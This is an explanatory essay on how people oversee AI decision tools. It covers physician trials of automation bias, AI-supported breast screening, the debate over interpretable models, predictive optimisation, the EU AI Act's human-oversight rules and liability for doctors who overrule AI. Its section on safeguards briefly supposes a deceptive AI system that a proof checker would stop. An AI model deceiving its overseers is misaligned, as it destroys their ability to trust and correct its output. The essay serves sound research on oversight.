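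A program can catch an invented legal citation by looking up the case in a database, without understanding any law. Catching a false account of a real case requires reading the decision and comparing it with the argument that cites it, so understanding will matter more if these errors replace invented cases.

If the images of Minab were out of date, even a system that identified every building in them correctly would have described the site as it used to be. A more capable system might have flagged the images as old and requested new ones. A simple rule that blocks a strike when the latest image is older than a set limit might have done the same.

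## Trials of people deciding with a tool's advice

The public does not know whether anyone checked the Minab target before approving it. Researchers can study the same problem by giving people a tool's advice, sometimes deliberately wrong, on cases with known answers and recording what they decide. Most of these experiments involve doctors.

### Doing better than the better partner

A tool can improve a person's decisions, yet the two together can still be less accurate than the tool alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of them did better alone. The combination tended to do worse than the better of the two at making decisions, and to outperform both at creating content. It also outperformed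 both when people alone were better than the AI.

Suppose a doctor working alone diagnoses 70 of 100 patients correctly, a tool diagnoses 80, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only the tool is right about 24 patients, and only the doctor is right about 14. If the doctor accepts a share p of the tool's 24 useful corrections and resists a share q of its 14 harmful ones, then

patients diagnosed correctly = 70 + 24p − 14(1 − q)

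A doctor who tossed a coin at every disagreement would get 75 right, which is better than working alone but worse than the tool. A doctor who always followed the tool would get 80. To get more than 80, the doctor has to recognise which of them is right when they disagree. Accepting 90% of the tool's useful corrections and resisting half of its harmful ones gives about 85.

The arithmetic is the same when the doctor is better than the tool, so it doesn't explain why combining the two improved results in those experiments. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task are also better at recognising bad advice about it.

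### Following wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea of automation bias to aviation research. It also describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after being shown suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

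Training people about AI does not remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and others tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a chatbot's output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half received sound recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

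Graders scored the physicians' reasoning at 84.9% on average when all the advice was sound and 73.3% when some of it was flawed. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with sound advice, its first choice was right in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the physicians consulted the chatbot, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

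However, the trial had no comparison group without access to the chatbot, so some of the gap may come from the help the second group missed rather than from harm caused by the errors.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues directly measured the harm from biased AI advice in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), because they also tested clinicians without AI. According to The Hospitalist, 457 clinicians in 13 American states read nine vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Ordinary AI predictions with explanations raised their accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, while predictions from a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. If these effects average out, a tool that was biased for more than about 28% of patients would lower accuracy overall, since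 4.4 / (4.4 + 11.3) ≈ 0.28.

### Explanations, sources and warnings

In Jabbour and colleagues' study, visual explanations of the tool's advice did not prevent the loss of accuracy from biased predictions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes another experiment, in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's predictions. Adding a map of the parts of the scan that had influenced the AI raised it to 88.5%, a further gain small enough to be due to chance.

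Citations have a stronger effect, and can make people more likely to accept both correct and incorrect advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with a language model. When the model cited a source that supported its answer, physicians who had been wrong accepted its correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% without such a source. But physicians who had been right resisted its incorrect advice only 35% of the time when it cited such a source, compared with 92% when it did not.

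With those rates in the formula above, supporting sources raise the number of correct diagnoses from about 77 to 79. If the tool were no better than the doctor, with each diagnosing 70 patients correctly, the sources would lower the number from about 75 to 73. So a citation is useful if the tool is much more accurate than its user, and otherwise may only make the tool's errors more convincing. But the comparison was not randomized, so answers with good sources may have differed from the rest in other ways.

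A warning about a particular case seems more promising. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial of 72 physicians who could consult GPT-5.1's recommendations on six vignettes. Three recommendations again contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, along with a red, amber or green light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The trial tested both measures together, so it doesn't show how much the light contributed. The light would help less with errors that all the models tend to make.

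### Doctors who saw the recoveries

Someone who receives wrong advice once may be unable to tell that it is wrong, but feedback over many cases should reveal the problem. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether it does in two experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether they had recovered.

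The labels were meaningless, since both labeled groups of patients recovered at the same rates. In the first experiment, 70% recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

| Drug | AI's label for the patients | Share treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
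|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | Highly sensitive | 89% | 70 | 50 |
| Effective | Lowly sensitive | 56% | 51 | 50 |
| Useless | Highly sensitive | 78% | 68 | 0 |
| Useless | Lowly sensitive | 37% | 47 | 0 |

The labels affected the physicians' choices, which limited what they could learn. In the second experiment, a typical physician treated about 23 of the 30 highly sensitive patients and saw 16 recover. Of the seven left untreated, about five recovered. The rates are nearly the same, but 16 recoveries after treatment are much easier to notice than five without it. In both experiments, the average rating for highly sensitive patients was close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. One would expect this rating from people who ignored the untreated patients.

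The physicians' mistake was partly excusable, because they knew nothing else about the disease and medical training teaches doctors to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. The effect may also have little to do with AI, because members of the public had made the same mistake in an earlier version that did not explicitly attribute the labels to AI. Still, the experiments cast doubt on the idea that doctors will discover a faulty tool just by using it, since the physicians got an immediate and unambiguous result for every patient, which doctors rarely get in practice.

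### Fewer readers, more cancers found

The strongest evidence for a narrow tool comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to that procedure or to AI-supported screening. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists using the AI found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading work.

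Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) give the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. These include interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
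| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI support, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial does not establish the reduction reported in headlines. The trial was designed to check that AI support did not raise the rate by more than 20%, and it showed this. The improvement in the share of cancers caught is better established.

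These figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, and that doctors later diagnosed about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. AI-supported screening therefore found 76 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other additional cancers would probably have been found later, and some might never have caused symptoms. The trial has not shown how many there were of each kind, or whether AI support saves lives. Still, AI-supported screening matched the old procedure on interval cancers with little more than half the reading, which is a considerable achievement.

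The arrangement also limits the harm from a wrong score. If the AI gives a low score to an image of a cancer, the image doesn't get a second reading, but a radiologist still examines all of it.

### Faster diagnosis without better diagnosis

Prof. Valmed is a language model system that European regulators have certified for medical use. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes a trial in which 82 physicians in Germany and Norway diagnosed three published cases. One patient was a 61-year-old man with hearing loss, joint pain, blurred vision and red eyes. He had Cogan syndrome, which is rare. Half of the physicians could use Prof. Valmed. The others could use any resource except language models, according to the trial's registry entry on Syfrah.

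In Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026), physicians who used the tool Prof. Valmed improved on their first attempts by about as much as those who didn't. Accuracy rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with the tool and from 23.3% to 35.0% without it. But physicians with the tool took an average of 94 seconds per case, while the others took 206. Those who used the tool were also overconfident, rating their confidence at 57% on average afterward.

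On its own, Prof. Valmed was right 33.3% of the time, the same as the physicians who used it. The researchers found signs that physicians relied on it too much, and people who mostly adopt a tool's answers can't do much better than the tool. Three difficult cases are too few to show how it would perform with ordinary patients, especially as only about a quarter of the physicians were rheumatologists. The time saved could still be valuable, since a doctor could look into two cases in the time one had taken.

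An earlier trial suggests that doctors can also underuse a good tool. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of 50 physicians access to GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

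Later trials were more encouraging. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. But physicians and AI together did not clearly outperform AI alone.

### Knowledge lost in conversation

Members of the public face an additional difficulty, because they may not know which symptoms to mention. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine having one of ten medical problems at home. Participants named conditions that might explain the problem and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine.

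Given the full scenarios directly, the chatbots named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same chatbots did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than a control group without chatbots. The chatbots alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, compared with less than 44.2% for people using them, who did no better than the control group.

The transcripts show that information was lost at two points. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important details, and chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations. People then often left the relevant condition out of their final answers. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and people were hardly better than chance at picking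 out the correct ones.

Sometimes the chatbot was at fault. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Neither medical exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures well, so a hospital that wanted to offer such a chatbot to the public would have to test it with real people. All three models are now old. Newer ones may ask better questions, but a higher exam score would not show that they do.

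### Working without the tool again

Relying on a tool may also weaken the skills people need to check it or manage without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI to spot growths in the bowel in late 2021. The centres used the AI on some days and not on others. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, 28.4% of the time in the three months before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

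This was an observational study, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the fall. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres could take more people from their waiting lists. Those patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have missed more. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex did not remove the difference, but the patients may have differed in other ways. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

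In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, also below the original 28.4%. If the decline in skill is real, trials may exaggerate the benefit of such tools, because they compare doctors using AI with doctors who have become worse at working without it. The figures would be much less worrying if the patients had changed. Not every study of AI in colonoscopy has found a loss of skill, and Budzyń and two co-authors later described their own work as "hypothesis-generating".

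van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a published letter about the study, distinguish automation bias from a gradual shift of attention. A doctor who leaves the spotting to AI may spend more effort on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI fails, for example by scheduling regular work with it switched off.

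People can also learn a tool's mistakes. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, a simulated AI helped participants classify tissue samples but was always wrong about one type. Participants kept making the same error after the advice stopped. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, an experiment with 175 students, found that a warning reduced this effect.

### Planted errors, written cases and better models

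Experiments on automation bias usually contain far more wrong advice than a good tool would give. The advice was wrong for 30% of the later mammograms in Dratsch's experiment and half of the vignettes in Qazi's. Results can be very different when tools make only their own errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 AI-assisted readings of lung tissue, in which pathologists corrected a wrong diagnosis in 477 and lost accuracy in 32. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians corrected 384 errors after seeing the AI's advice and changed 46 right answers to wrong ones.

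That favourable balance came from accurate tools, so it does not show that the clinicians could tell good advice from bad. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a study of 185 medical students, found that 65 became more accurate with AI and 26 less accurate. Both groups rated the AI's influence on them more highly than did students whose accuracy had not changed, so how influenced students felt did not show whether the AI had helped them.

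It is therefore safer not to rely on people to sense when a tool is wrong. In the Swedish trial, a radiologist examined every image, whatever its score. The traffic lights in Qazi's second trial flagged particular answers that needed checking. A doctor who knows little about a rare disease and sees only a confident diagnosis has neither safeguard.

Vignettes leave out much of what happens in a clinic. Somebody has already selected the relevant facts, and the doctor can't order another test or see the patient again next week. In a clinic, those options might expose bad advice, but time pressure might make doctors more likely to accept it. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a 2026 trial with real patients, found no sign that doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes, which were almost indistinguishable from those of doctors without its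 help. This is reassuring about automation bias, but it also means the trial found no improvement in the decisions recorded in the notes.

Better models could change the results in either direction. They will give wrong advice less often, but people may then become less alert to it. A human check can also add less when the tool makes fewer mistakes. If the tool in the earlier example were right for 98 of 100 patients and the doctor still right for about 70, the doctor could correct the tool in at most 1.4 cases. Wrongly rejecting 5% of the tool's useful corrections would cancel that gain.

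## When it is reasonable to rely on a tool

If doctors often can't tell when a tool is wrong, they need another reason to rely on it. They could trust tests of how often it is right, or insist on a tool whose workings people can inspect.

### Tested reliability or readable models

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that testing whether a tool works matters more than being able to explain how it works. Medicine has long used treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers are still unsure why lithium steadies people's moods. Doctors have also harmed patients by relying on plausible explanations. Surgeons used to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they thought this would stop the cancer from returning, and only clinical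 trials proved them wrong.

London wants regulators to approve each AI system only for particular tasks, as they approve drugs for particular illnesses, after trials comparing it with existing care. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", because simpler models can be less accurate and miss more disease. He thinks it would have been a mistake to use the pneumonia model for a decision nobody had tested it on, but that its low risk scores for asthma patients were not a fault in the model.

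Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for models that people can read. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. She argues that people rarely have to give up accuracy to avoid one when the data consists of meaningful facts, such as age and number of convictions. One of her examples is a complete model for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years:

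1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three previous offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

These rules have error rates similar to those of COMPAS on the records from Broward County. By Rudin's count, COMPAS requires more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of the forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one mistake. If the company is right that the risk score uses only six inputs, about 6% of the forms will have a mistake in at least one of those. A judge can also see what readable rules leave out. COMPAS doesn't take into account the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

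Rudin rejects the common compromise of using a second, simpler model to explain a black box. If the explanation matches the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are. She proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version of the rule would require sellers to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

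That ban would not affect the cases London worries about, in which the readable model is less accurate. The two mainly disagree about how often such cases arise. When predictions are based on a short list of facts about a person, the evidence favours Rudin, since simple formulas were as accurate as COMPAS and nearly as accurate as the best entries in the Fragile Families contest. For language models, there is hardly a readable alternative yet, because researchers can trace only a small part of what the models do.

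Inspection and testing also miss different faults. Amsterdam's officials could read Smart Check's model but did not foresee how it would treat new applicants, and tests on hospital records could not expose the asthma problem. London's comparison with drugs is also imperfect, because aspirin acts on bodies, which are much the same in Michigan and Georgia, but a sepsis tool also depends on how each hospital keeps records and treats patients. A good result at one hospital is therefore weaker evidence that the tool will work at another.

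Philosophers at Monash University in Australia have since defended readable models on practical grounds, arguing that doctors may refuse to use a black box, and that even an accurate system doesn't help anyone if it isn't used. A 2025 review of the debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. This distinction makes sense only if the people who review an AI's advice can catch its errors.

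### How many cases are unusual, and what errors cost

Suppose a tool is right on 95% of ordinary cases but only 50% of unusual ones, while a person is right on 90% of both. If u is the share of cases that are unusual, then

tool's accuracy = 0.95 × (1 − u) + 0.50 × u = 0.95 − 0.45u

When 2% of cases are unusual, the tool is right 94.1% of the time and is more accurate than the person. When 20% are unusual, it is right only 86% of the time and is less accurate. The two are equally accurate when the share of unusual cases, u, is 0.05 / 0.45, or about 11%. People may also find unusual cases harder. If the person were right on only 70% of them, the tool would remain more accurate until 20% of cases were unusual.

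These percentages weight all errors equally. In 1,000 cases, 20 of them unusual, the tool makes 49 errors on ordinary cases and 10 on unusual ones, while the person makes 98 and 2. If an error on an ordinary case does one unit of harm and an error on an unusual case does k units, the total harm is 49 + 10k for the tool and 98 + 2k for the person.

| Cost of an error on an unusual case (k) | Tool's total cost | Person's total cost | Share of unusual cases at which the two are equal |
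|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 100 | 11.1% |
| 5 | 99 | 108 | 2.4% |
| 10 | 149 | 118 | 1.2% |

When 2% of cases are unusual, the person becomes the better choice once k exceeds about 6. k could easily be that high if an error on an ordinary case leads to a needless second scan and an error on an unusual case to a missed brain bleed. A hospital will seldom know u or k exactly, but it can work out which values would change its decision and judge whether they are plausible.

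### When a correct prediction leads to a bad decision

This arithmetic assumes that a correct answer leads to a good decision. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that it often does not. "Predictive optimisation" is their term for systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future so that an institution can make a decision about that person. They collected 47 possible examples and examined eight closely, including COMPAS and Optum's cost score.

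Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast, because the umbrella doesn't affect the rain. A forecast is rarely enough for decisions about people. Suppose two students are equally likely to drop out of college, one because she is moving to another city and the other because he is failing his courses. Tutoring could help only the second student, but a perfect forecast of who will drop out would not distinguish them. A decision can also change the outcome. A judge who sets higher bail because a defendant is predicted to reoffend may make the defendant more likely to do so.

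People may also change their behaviour to get a better score. One proposed system would have allocated donated kidneys according to how long each patient was likely to live after a transplant. Younger patients would have scored higher, so those with failing kidneys would have had less reason to protect them. People need a way to challenge mistakes, too. After adopting a predictive algorithm in 2013, the Dutch authorities wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, often because of incorrect data that the parents had no way to correct.

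Wang and colleagues conclude that institutions should treat such systems as illegitimate unless the developer shows how they avoid these flaws. Putting the burden of proof on developers is reasonable, but many of the flaws also affect decisions made without software. A judge who sets bail by intuition is also guessing about the future and can make a reoffence more likely, so an institution that rejects a tool still has to show that its alternative is better.

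A prediction can even look more accurate because people acted on it and caused harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that gives radiotherapy to patients with terminal cancer. To spare patients pointless side effects, the hospital decides to treat only those who a model predicts will live longest. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients die sooner than they would have with treatment, and their deaths make the model look more accurate.

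Suppose, using invented numbers, that the hospital used to treat all its patients, 100 with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. Six months later, 60 of the patients with slow-growing tumours were alive, and they would have been alive without treatment too. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 were alive. Without radiotherapy, only 20 of this second group survive. Total survivors fall from 100 to 80, but the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the patients it ranked lower now die more often. Anyone monitoring only the AUC would think the model had improved.

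Conversely, if a model identifies people at high risk of a heart attack and doctors prevent many of those attacks, its predictions will look worse. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest keeping this possibility in mind when interpreting results such as the low AUC of Epic's first sepsis tool.

They also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it to choose treatments, it has made no difference to patients' outcomes. Calibrated means that, for example, 40% of the patients given a 40% chance of survival do survive. When a model stays calibrated in this way, either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only for patients whom the treatment doesn't affect. The proof covers a simple situation in which the hospital previously treated everyone or no one and the model uses a single yes-or-no fact, but it shows why a model that stays accurate may not be helping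 patients.

They argue that the best test is to give the model to a randomly chosen group of doctors and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. This follows from London's comparison with drugs, which regulators approve because patients who take them do better, not because somebody can predict who will recover.

### Four safeguards

Such trials are slow, and institutions can take other precautions in the meantime.

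**Local testing.** A hospital or court can run a tool on its own cases before anyone acts on the results. This reveals differences between places, such as the very different alert thresholds that Epic's second sepsis tool needed in Michigan and at Emory. Developers built the Public Safety Assessment, an American tool for bail decisions, using 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. Yet according to Wang and colleagues, violent reoffending in some places that used the tool was less than a tenth as common as in its training data, so courts there detained too many people. A local test could have exposed this, but it cannot expose a bad proxy label if the local records use the same label.

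**Abstaining.** A tool can pass unfamiliar cases to a person. In the example above, suppose 20% of cases are unusual, and a detector catches 70% of them but mistakenly flags 10% of the ordinary ones. If the person handles every flagged case, the combined accuracy is 91.2%, compared with 86% for the tool alone and 90% for the person alone. If the detector caught fewer than 55% of the unusual cases, leaving every case to the person would be more accurate. A tool's own confidence may be a poor detector, since KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 99% while its rings were being surrounded.

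A doctor can use a tool as a second opinion by recording a diagnosis before seeing the tool's, with another person settling disagreements. This saves the doctor no work, but it keeps the tool's answer from influencing the doctor's diagnosis. Suppose each case is a yes-or-no question, the doctor and the other person are each right 90% of the time, and all errors are unrelated. The procedure would then get 98.1% of ordinary cases right and need the other person for 14% of them. On unusual cases, where the tool does no better than chance, it would be right only 90% of the time, the same as one person alone.

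**Outputs that people can check.** Mathematicians did not have to trust Alpöge, Claude or Anthropic to accept their proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because independent proof checkers confirmed every step. This is the strongest of the four safeguards, since even a deceptive system can't get a false proof past a sound checker. People still have to make sure that the theorem states what they meant. A prediction that a defendant will reoffend can't be checked this way, and people can verify only part of it, such as whether the criminal record behind it is correct.

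### European rules on human oversight

The European Union's AI Act relies heavily on people to catch errors made by "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in education, asylum and criminal justice. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, "remain aware" of automation bias, overrule the system and stop it. Before anyone acts on a match from a system that identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, two competent people must verify it separately. National or EU law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities.

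None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law dated 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*) postponed them. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. One reason for the delay was that standards bodies had missed their deadlines for the technical standards that companies need. By October, they had published only one, on quality management.

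*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that the law requires awareness of automation bias but does not explicitly require anyone to reduce it. A warning in the manual may not be enough, since doctors in Pakistan followed a chatbot's errors even after training in how to evaluate its output. The law also places the duty on the developer, although the hospital or agency using the tool controls some causes of the bias, such as workload, training and time pressure. Laux and Ruschemeier want future standards to draw on current research and hold both the developer and the organization using the tool accountable.

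Enforcement will also be difficult. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is "effective". Approving one wrong output doesn't prove automation bias, since careful people also make mistakes. An inspector would need a record of many decisions and the right answer for each.

### Doctors who overrule a tool

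American malpractice law could discourage doctors from overruling an AI. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When an AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% sided with the patient (Bettelheim, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, 2026), compared with 50.0% when the AI had missed it too (2 Minute Medicine, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, 2025). Jurors were more lenient when they knew how often the AI was wrong. When both had missed the bleed, telling jurors how often the AI's negative results were mistaken cut the share siding with the patient to about a third (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025).

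In a later experiment that AJMC (2026) describes, the AI had again flagged a bleed that the radiologist ruled out. Jurors sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had read the scan twice, first without the AI and then with it, than when the radiologist had read it only once. Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) puts the difference at almost 50%. The more careful procedure therefore also seems to protect doctors legally, if they have time for it.

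These were short written cases, and real jurors hear far more evidence. The doctor was also wrong in every case, so the experiments do not show how jurors would treat a doctor who followed bad advice from an AI. They still suggest that doctors have an incentive not to overrule a tool, because a doctor who does so and is right usually gains no legal benefit, while one who is wrong may face a less sympathetic jury. Bernstein worries that doctors will protect themselves by ordering unnecessary scans. They could also simply agree with the tool.

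Brian Sheppard, a law professor at Seton Hall University, told AJMC (2026) that he expects AI developers to be better able to shield themselves from liability. In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws that protect clinicians when AI products harm patients. It also wants developers to carry liability insurance and disclose how well their products perform.

### Whether a human decision is a real safeguard

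Letting a person overrule a tool on yes-or-no questions reduces errors only if the person is right more than half the time when they overrule it. If the tool and person from the earlier example make unrelated errors, the person is right in only 32% of their disagreements about ordinary cases, but in 90% of their disagreements about unusual ones.

The person should therefore defer to the tool on ordinary cases and overrule it on unusual ones. Someone who did this perfectly would raise accuracy from the tool's 94.1% to 94.9% if 2% of cases were unusual, and from 86% to 94% if 20% were. If 2% were unusual, someone who couldn't tell the two kinds apart would do best to accept all of the tool's answers, so giving them the final decision would not change any results.

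To recognise an unusual case, a person usually needs information that the tool lacks. A doctor who examines a patient may notice something missing from the record, but an officer who approves a target using the same outdated image as the software has no extra information. The person also needs enough time to look and enough protection if they disagree. These needs remain when tools improve. The forum post *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* argues that accuracy makes people trust a system more and notice its failures less.

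An institution can test whether its reviewers are a safeguard by slipping in practice cases where the tool's advice is known to be wrong and counting how many errors they catch. It can also record every time they overrule the tool and later check who was right. A biopsy can settle this for a suspected tumour, but the check is often impossible in court, because a judge who detains a defendant never learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released. Requiring a human to decide in court lets the public know whom to hold responsible, but it gives little evidence that the decisions are better.
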